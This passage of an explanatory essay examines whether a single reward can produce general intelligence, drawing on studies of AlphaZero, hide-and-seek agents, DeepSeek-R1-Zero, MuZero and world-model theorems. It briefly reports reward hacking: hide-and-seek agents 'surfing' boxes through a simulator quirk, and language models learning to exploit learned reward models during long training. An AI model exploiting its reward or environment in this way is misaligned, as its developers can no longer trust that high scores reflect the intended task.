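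An ability may also be a by-product of something useful. Roitblat cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who pointed to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between the arches. The spandrels are richly decorated, but they exist only because arches leave gaps. If some abilities arose this way, an agent would end up with more skills than its environment demanded. That would suit Silver and Sutton's purposes, but it would count against the claim that every ability serves reward.

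The stronger claim, that one can build general intelligence this way, is easier to test. Researchers would have to fix the world, the reward and the amount of training in advance. They would also have to list the skills they expect the agent to learn, excluding any that are rewarded directly. If the agent then scored highly without most of those skills, that world didn't require them. Researchers could also train other agents in the same world on unrelated rewards. If the pebble agent and the battery agent had little in common, the choice of reward would matter more than Silver and colleagues suggest.

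A failure to reach a high score would be harder to interpret. The conjecture is only about "powerful" agents and "complex" environments, so defenders could blame the learning algorithm or say that the world was too simple. The failure would count against the conjecture only if they had committed to a particular agent and world beforehand.

### Interaction plus goals

Precup presents the 2021 paper as a thought experiment, and on her opening slide she added "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough" under its title. Her version includes interaction, which the original title left out. Roitblat had objected that reward is not enough by itself because the environment also matters, and the squirrel and pebble examples are persuasive almost entirely because of the environment.

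Precup doesn't explain what she means by the plural "goals". She notes on one slide that different agents may pursue different goals, such as a full stomach or a clean kitchen. If that is all she means, the argument is unchanged, and each agent still has one reward.

If an agent has many goals, its skills no longer have to come from the obstacles to a single goal. A robot that fetches rakes, waters beans and collects pebbles needs a variety of skills even in a dull garden, and it can earn reward for bringing the rake when its owner asks. But the argument can no longer rely on the fourth premise, that almost any reward would do. The breadth of the agent's skills now depends partly on its goals, which someone has to supply.

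## What agents trained on one reward have learned

An ideal test of whether one reward leads to many skills would train an agent in a rich world, with no human data and an unchanging reward. The closest experiments each fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Game-playing agents started without human data but trained in narrow environments. Language models handle a wide range of problems, but they learned from a huge amount of human text before receiving any reward.

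### AlphaZero's knowledge of chess

AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It learned by playing itself, so it could not have picked up the ideas in chess books from human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it had learned those ideas anyway.

Their main tool was the probe. For a position x, let h(x) be the numbers that one layer of the network computes, and let c(x) be the value of a human concept, such as whether White has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). A probe is a formula

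c(x) ≈ w · h(x) + b

in which the researchers fit w and b to many positions and keep most of the weights in w at zero. A formula this simple can't work out much chess by itself. If it predicts the concept better from h(x) than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something close to the concept.

Many concepts passed this test, from simple ones to a full evaluation of the position. Early in training, the network's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material, the pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only later. Concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

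Probes can show that a network contains information, but not that it uses the information to choose moves. The probes also recovered the concepts incompletely, and AlphaZero appears to have learned things that people haven't. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 follow-up, found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. It also had four leading grandmasters study example positions, to test whether people could understand and apply the new concepts.

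AlphaZero learned to keep its king safe although nobody rewarded it for doing so. This is good evidence that abilities can develop because they help an agent earn some other reward. But these abilities were all about chess. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi, for which DeepMind trained separate networks, and the chess network could not play either game.

Self-play also made the reward easy to find, because even two beginners produce some wins and the opponent improves as fast as the learner. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles has no matched opponent to help it discover quarrying.

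### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) moved self-play into a simulated physical world. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders received 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team received this reward. The only other reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area.

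No reward mentioned boxes or ramps. The agents nevertheless went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" the box to the shelter.
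6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was gripping. Surfing shows how inventive the agents were, and that a reward can teach an agent skills that work only because of a quirk in its environment.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the skills were useful for anything else by giving the agents five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. For four of the tasks, they reset the last layer of each network and then trained the network further on the new task. For object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier that read its memory.

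| New task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

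The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, but this gave them no advantage when they had to protect a cylinder instead. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills remained tied to the game in which they had learned them. This counts against Silver and colleagues' stronger claim, which requires an agent to achieve a variety of goals, not just have a variety of skills. The evidence is limited because the world was small, and Baker and colleagues thought it probably offered no more than six strategies. In 2021, DeepMind continued this line of work with agents trained on a great many different games.

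### Skills from a single goal

Both game experiments relied on opponents to provide gradually harder problems. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained agents without this progression. They gave a simulated robot arm one picture of success, such as a block in the left-hand bin, with no reward for getting closer, no demonstrations and no easier goals. They tested three such arm tasks and one spiral maze. A robot acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task.

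The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, teaches the agent to predict where its actions lead. It turns a situation and an action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and a possible future situation into another list ψ(g). Training takes a recorded moment, the situation g₁ that really came some steps later, and other situations g₂, g₃, … from elsewhere in the recordings. Apart from a small correction term, it maximises

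log [ e^{φ(s, a)·ψ(g₁)} / Σ_j e^{φ(s, a)·ψ(g_j)} ]

so that φ(s, a)·ψ(g) becomes large when the action tends to lead to g. The agent then prefers actions that score highly for its goal. A failed attempt is still useful because it teaches the agent how to get to wherever it ended up.

The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before it ever succeeded at a task. On average, its first success came after 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block from one bin to another, and 15,895 at inserting a peg. It did better than both agents that received a hand-designed reward for progress and agents that practised on a range of easier goals. Agents with different random starting points found different solutions. One pushed the block against a wall and flicked it into the other bin, and another lifted it across.

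This is the best evidence here for the reply that an agent can learn a great deal before it finds any reward. But the title overstates the result. The agent always tried to reach the one goal, but it also trained its policy on many other goals taken from its recordings. It did worse when Liu and colleagues restricted that training to the one goal. The method also failed when they replaced the two lists of numbers with one ordinary network, and they cannot yet explain why it explores so well. When they set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it and got stuck.

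### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Since 2025, much of the argument has moved to language models, largely because of an experiment that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating human-written answers and went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems.

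The reward was the sum of two equally weighted checks. The accuracy check was an ordinary verifiable reward, and the format check tested whether the reasoning was between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Neither check depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers avoided a learned reward model here because they had found that models learn to exploit one during long training.

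For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with each other. If answer i received reward r_i, its advantage was

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are correct, then, ignoring the format check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, the model learned from about 5.3 million answers.

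The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. In one solution it stopped partway, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

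The model learned to check its work without being rewarded for doing so, which resembles what Silver and colleagues predicted. But accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, so the higher limit explains some of the growth. More importantly, the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning that reinforcement learning can bring out.

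R1-Zero also failed to learn things that its reward did not require. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When the researchers later added a reward for staying in one language, performance fell slightly. An agent can therefore earn a high reward without learning a skill that people want, such as readable reasoning.

### From R1-Zero to an assistant

To make a general assistant, Guo and colleagues went back to the base model and trained it in four stages. They first had it imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning with the accuracy check and the language reward. In the third stage, the model imitated a larger set of examples, including its own best answers and material on writing and other tasks that need little reasoning.

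The final stage of training combined the automatic checks with two reward models. One learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the other learned to score safety from 106,000 labelled examples. These two rewards were used only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them.

| Test (%) | R1-Zero | After first examples | After reasoning rewards | After more examples | Final R1 |
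|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Answers preferred by a judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero was already about as good at competition mathematics as the final model, R1, but it followed fewer than half of the precise instructions it was given. Most of the later improvement in instruction following came from training on examples and from rewards based on preferences. The stage that rewarded correct reasoning raised the instruction score by only 0.3 points, though other experiments have found that such training can affect instruction following more strongly. The broader training also lowered some scores. R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, down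 from R1-Zero's 75.8%, and 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, down from 88.1%.

The rule for checking R1-Zero's answers never changed, but which answer earned the reward depended on the question, so its reward also wasn't fixed in quite the way the pebble robot's is. The model had to read each question and do the task it described, at least for questions that a program could mark.

### Did the reward create the abilities?

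R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable at problems the base model could sometimes solve. To separate these, researchers let both models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.05%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the second.

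Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They found that the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts fell.

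Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved in one set, and for 24 of those problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in coding, where a guess would rarely pass every test. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what this kind of training can achieve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning went beyond its own base model.

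*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller version of the same finding. A model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that most of the early gain came from presenting answers in the required format, although 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format didn't count.

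Researchers often call this effect "sharpening", but the word can be misleading. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried sharpening a small base model directly by making its likely answers likelier. On 120 AIME problems, this recovered none of the improvement from reinforcement learning. They then had the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%, while rules that inserted words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

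So the training had changed only a few decisions, and the base model could carry on competently after each one. But it did not make those decisions reliably by itself, so it still lacked part of the skill, like a chess player who needs a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25.

### Going beyond the base model

Ordinary training has trouble going further because of how the advantage is calculated. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems. This is another case where a rare reward is difficult to find, and pretraining helps by making some correct answers likely enough to appear.

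Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around it. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so the base model could not have seen solutions to its puzzles. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 128 attempts, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This alone soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally found a complete solution. After they switched back to pass-or-fail, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved the whole family.

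That is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model something it could not previously do. It is weaker evidence for learning from one unchanging reward, because the model needed a second reward that people had designed to guide it towards the first. In a separate set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

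In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's reasoning on 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised success within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied new ways of reasoning, and the reward helped the models consolidate them.

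A more direct defence of learning from reward is that getting better at single steps lets a model solve problems that take many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The paper describes this as a change from being unable to solve the problem to being able to.

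In this example, whether the model already had the ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows. With a success rate of 0.24%, it has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. For a user who asks once, the rise from 0.24% to 17% matters a great deal, whether or not the model already had the ability.

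Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then giving them problems that required two to five operations. The success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. However, some individual skills got worse because training raised the average reward at their expense.

Other experiments disagree about whether models learn to combine skills in this way:

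- Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning taught models new skills by combining old ones.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model to reach a target number by arithmetic. It went on to solve problems with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that it had not met in training.
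- *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first imitated some two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, although it had the separate skills.

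A possible explanation is that the models differed in how often they combined skills by chance before training. A reward can strengthen this habit only if the model sometimes does it already. This would also fit *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). The paper recommends training on tasks that combine skills because this also improves the separate skills, while practising skills separately may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them.

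The evidence favours Yue and colleagues about ordinary pass-or-fail training, but not about reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero learned about king safety without any human games, so its training must have created that knowledge. This was possible because self-play kept supplying problems of the right difficulty. Language models have needed partial credit, combined tasks or a teacher to get a similar effect. Most of these studies used small models and short training runs (Wang and colleagues trained for only 100 steps), so much longer training might achieve more.

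### Starting from scratch again

A new agent trained without human data in a world much richer than a board game would be better evidence. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build one, but in September 2026 it was still recruiting senior researchers. Kahn described its ambition to build on the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, but did not describe a trained agent. An agent that keeps learning many skills from one stream of experience would also need to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new erases something old. Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton thinks this problem can be solved.

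The strongest AI models of 2026 are far more capable than any agent described above, but they can't settle the question. Their developers combine pretraining on human text with imitation, human preferences and automatic checks on many kinds of task, so it is especially hard to tell what the reward contributed, the problem Roitblat raised. The models' breadth might come from being rewarded on a variety of tasks, which would support Precup's "Interaction + Goals" more than it would support the original hypothesis.

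Developers could learn what each ingredient contributes by removing one at a time. For example, they could train two copies of the same pretrained model with the same amount of computation, one on a single reward in a single rich world and the other on many separate tasks. If the first copy became as good as the second at tasks that neither had practised, that would be good evidence that one reward can produce broad capability. It still wouldn't show that an agent could succeed without pretraining on human text.

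## What a single-reward agent knows about other goals

The agents in these experiments learned skills that nobody had rewarded directly, but a user needs more than skill from an assistant. Suppose the pebble robot's owner asks for the rake. To bring it, the robot needs:

- the skill to grip a long object and carry it across the lawn
- the knowledge of where the rake is
- some means for the request to direct that skill and knowledge towards the rake

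A robot can have some of the abilities it needs to follow an instruction without having the others. A robot that drags branches off the pebbles every day has the skill to move a rake, but it may have no record of where the rake is. If it steers around the rake each morning, it knows the location but still doesn't fetch the rake when asked. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents could push and lock boxes, but they needed further training before they would build a shelter around a cylinder.

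Silver and colleagues argue mainly about how skilled an agent can become, while the steering objection is mainly about whether people can direct it. Knowledge matters to both, because an agent that doesn't know what another goal requires can't pursue it well, even if it is willing to follow instructions.

### Two levers

Suppose a robot sits in front of two levers. Each pull of the pebble lever drops one pebble. The door lever drops no pebbles, but each pull opens a door with probability q, and the door closes after one step. Nothing behind the door affects the pebbles.

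With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the pebble lever forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This is the best policy whether q is 0, 0.5 or 1, so nobody could tell from the policy alone whether the door lever works. If the robot keeps only the policy from its training, it doesn't know whether the door lever works either.

Exploration can change this. The robot has to try both levers to find out which one gives pebbles. If it acts at random on a tenth of its steps, it will pull the door lever about 50 times in 1,000 steps, and its camera will show how often the door opens. Fifty pulls are enough to estimate q, usually to within about 0.14.

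Whether the robot keeps this information depends on what it learns from its observations. If it learns only the value of each action, its estimates will settle at 10 for the pebble lever and 9 for the door lever, whatever q is. The door lever's value is 0.9 × 10 because pulling it gives no pebble now and the value of the next step is discounted. If the robot learns a world model that predicts the next camera image, the model will have to include q. Exploration therefore provides evidence about other goals, but the reward gives the robot no reason to keep it.

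A richer world can also change the result. Suppose the open door leads to a room where the robot can collect two pebbles at every step, which is worth 20. The value V of pulling the door lever until the door opens then satisfies

V = 0.9 [20q + (1 − q)V], so V = 18q / (0.1 + 0.9q)

This is more than 10 whenever q is above 1/9. The best pebble policy now depends on the door, as Silver and colleagues would expect in a complex world, but we can infer from it only whether q is above or below 1/9. A robot whose door lever works 20% of the time behaves like one whose lever works 90% of the time, although the difference would matter to a user who wanted to leave in a hurry. Each new choice between the door and something else of known value would further narrow the possible range of q.

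### Models that need only get the reward right

An agent with a world model may still know nothing about the door. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should accurately model whatever affects its plans for earning reward, rather than try to predict everything. Silver and Singh co-wrote the paper a year before *Reward is enough* appeared.

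The definition uses the same kind of update as the value estimates described earlier. For a policy π and any function v that gives each situation a number, a model produces the update

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses in situation s, and S′ is the next situation according to the model. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set.

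In the original lever example, with no pebbles behind the door, suppose q is really 0.5 but a robot has a false model in which the door never opens. The value of future pebbles is 10 whether the door is open or shut, so the false model gives the same updates as the true one. The error shows up only with a function that depends on the door, such as one that a person who wanted it open might use. If the function is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, then for the policy "pull the door lever", the true model gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the false one gives 0.

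Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. If the rewards are known, a world with |S| situations and |A| actions needs |A| sufficiently different policies and |S| sufficiently different functions. The lever world has two situations and two actions, so two such policies and two such functions are enough.

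An agent with one reward may never need such a variety of functions. In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required a model to give the correct value for every possible policy, but only for the agent's own reward. They proved that if a feature of the world never affects those values, models can differ in how they treat it and still meet the requirement. Planning with any of these models still gives an optimal policy in the real world. A robot could therefore have a completely wrong model of the door and still plan perfectly for pebbles and correctly judge every other way of collecting them.

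That result shows which errors an agent can make without losing reward, and limited capacity is a reason to expect that it will make some. Silver and colleagues say that in rich environments the space of potential knowledge is "far larger than the capacity of the agent". Their example is an early human, who would need to know about polar bears and ice if born in the Arctic, but about lions and savannah if born in Africa. They conclude that an agent has to learn what its own life requires. But an agent that can't learn everything gets the most reward by leaving out whatever its reward doesn't depend on.

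Grimm and colleagues also found that an agent with limited capacity can do worse by trying to predict everything. The model that best fits the observations may give wrong values, even though another model of the same size would give the right ones. A richer world therefore makes more facts relevant to the reward but also adds more for the agent to ignore.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

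MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns this kind of model and uses it to search for moves, whereas AlphaZero searched using the true rules of the game. MuZero trains the model to predict rewards, values and the program's own choices of action, but not the next observation.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. They also replaced MuZero's separate value estimates with simulated play inside each model and tested how well the agents could plan with it.

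| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Training steps for each | 100,000 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Furthest prediction tested (steps) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the action sequences compared | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning that treats all actions alike | Partly works, but far worse than with the true model | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| Planning guided by the agent's learned policy | Beats the policy alone | Beats the policy alone | Does not beat the policy alone |

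The predictions were almost perfect a step or so ahead, but the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even when the agent followed its usual policy. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

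He and colleagues suggest that MuZero works well partly because its learned policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. A new goal would often require less familiar actions. These tests did not change the reward, so they showed that the models were unreliable about unfamiliar ways of earning the same reward. An agent with a new goal might also need to predict things that were irrelevant to its old reward.

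The study by He and colleagues covers one method on three small games with no randomness, and they warn against applying the results to methods with additional training objectives. They suspect that models which also learn to predict observations may generalise better when data are scarce. A developer could give a single-reward agent such a model, but the agent's knowledge of other goals would then come from the developer's choice of learning method as well as from the reward.

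### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve many goals and is good enough at those with many steps, its policy contains an accurate model of its world.

They assume a world with finitely many situations, where the agent can fully observe each situation and reach any one from any other. The probability that an action leads from one situation to another doesn't change over time. The agent takes as input a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

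The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

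For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of n = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Reducing this bound to a tenth would require a depth of 5,001. A higher failure rate also matters less as the goals get longer. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same error bound if it does so for goals of depth 451.

The lever world shows why this works. We can give a version of the robot that takes goals two ways to succeed in 50 pulls of the door lever: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first action. If q is 0.7, a perfect agent will choose "more than 34" when k is 34 and "at most 35" when k is 35. We can estimate q from the point where it switches, since 35/50 = 0.7. The room full of pebbles had only one such choice, with its threshold at 1/9, whereas this series of goals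 has a threshold for every possible count. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two options are about equally likely, which makes the estimate less exact.

Richens and colleagues note that the proof requires competence only at a suitable set of n goals, not at every possible goal. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

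The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, and δ and n are the same as in the first example, the error can be as large as 2.1 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard without knowing whether the door ever opens.

Richens and colleagues also proved that a myopic agent's policy places no useful limit on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. A myopic agent pursues only goals that must come true immediately after its first action. In the lever world, its best way to have the door open at the next step is to pull the door lever, whether the lever works 1% or 99% of the time.

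*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the main theorem to agents that choose at random and to worlds they can observe only in part. For agents that choose at random in a fully observed world, the error bound is looser. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the bound is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

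This version also requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that knew nothing about the lever could toss a coin between the two bets about the door and still have at least half the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two alternatives are enough, so the agent can be less general than Richens and colleagues required.

### What the theorem leaves open

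The theorem shows that an agent competent at many goals must have a world model. It does not cover an agent that has learned only one goal. Such an agent may lack a world model, as the lever world shows, but it does not have to, since a robot with one goal might happen to learn to predict its camera images.

The myopic result doesn't settle this either, because it concerns how far ahead an agent plans, not how many goals it has. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pebble robot would plan far ahead but might still have learned nothing about the door.

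Silver and colleagues could reply that in a rich enough world, one goal requires many subgoals, as an animal that only has to survive must forage, fight and flee. An agent competent at enough subgoals might contain much of the world model that the theorem requires. But those subgoals would all serve its reward, so it might still not learn about doors with no pebbles behind them. The proof also depends on giving the agent new goals, and a pebble robot has no input for them.

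The theorem does make knowledge a requirement for a good assistant. Richens and colleagues count following instructions among the goals it covers, so an agent that reliably carries out many long instructions has to know a lot about how its world works. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the aim of training a generalist as maximising

E_{e,g} [ Σ_t r_g(s_t, a_t) ]

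where e is the environment, g is the task and r_g is the reward for that task. A single fixed reward is the special case in which r_g is the same for every g. Training on that case alone never tests whether the agent knows what the other tasks would need.

Even when an agent contains a world model, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A world model that predicts the rake's position could help a planner fetch the rake, but something still has to give the planner that goal.

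### Adapting to a new reward

*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that if an agent has seen only its current reward, it has "no basis for adapting its behaviour" when that reward changes significantly. The paper accepts that the agent may cope with new situations under the old reward. Silver and colleagues define generalisation this way, as using past experience in new situations within one continuing life. Their example is a fruit-eating animal that comes across a new tree every day. The animal's task stays the same, whereas the owner's request for the rake gives the agent a new task.

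The argument applies to a robot that learns only the values of its two levers. Those values are 10 and 9 whether or not the door lever works, so they don't help the robot if its owner wants the door open. The argument doesn't apply to every agent with a single reward, because an agent also receives observations. A robot that has watched the door and learned to predict what it does could work out how to open it before ever being rewarded for doing so.

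The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards as separate numbers and letting it learn about all of them at once, including those that don't currently matter. If the lever robot also received a point each time the door opened, it could learn the best policy for opening the door while still collecting pebbles. It could then switch almost immediately when its owner's priorities changed. This would work well for requests that someone had anticipated. If nobody had thought to measure whether the door opened, the extra rewards wouldn't help, but a model that predicts the whole scene might.

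An agent can also learn things after a request arrives. If the door lever either always works or never does, the robot can find out which by pulling it once, so it hardly matters that it didn't know beforehand. An agent that never stops learning could fill many small gaps this way. Larger gaps are more serious, because a robot that has never needed Spanish can't learn it between a question and an answer. In both cases, the agent also needs a reason to learn something that its own reward doesn't require.

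### Subtasks that an agent sets itself

An agent might learn about other goals in advance by setting some for itself. *Scalar reward is not enough* gives a similar example from evolution, in which selection for reproduction produced animals with separate rewards for food, water and company. The paper accepts that an artificial agent could in principle develop its own internal rewards, but considers it more practical for designers to supply them.

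Sutton wants agents to create their own. His proposed design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "pull the door lever until the door opens". Sutton outlined the design in a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, as a progression of five steps. In the lever world they might go like this:

1. The robot constructs a feature, a number that is high when the door is open.
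2. It sets itself the subtask of making that number high.
3. It learns an option that achieves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which for q = 0.5 would predict an open door after two pulls on average, and no pebbles meanwhile.
5. It uses that prediction in its plans, treating the whole option as a single step.

The robot would then know how to open the door and roughly how long it takes, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It could also build new features from old ones, and so work up to larger subtasks. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, finding out what it could do with each.

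This is a good reply to the claim that one reward must leave an agent ignorant of everything else. Practising many subtasks would also take the agent away from its usual behaviour, which helps with the problem of unfamiliar actions that He and colleagues found in MuZero. An agent competent at enough subtasks might come close to meeting the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem.

The main reward still influences what the agent learns from its subtasks. Sutton has worked with colleagues on "reward-respecting" subtasks, in which the agent continues to count its ordinary reward while it pursues the feature. In simplified form, the robot would maximise the sum of

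- the pebbles it collects on the way
- the value of the situation in which it stops
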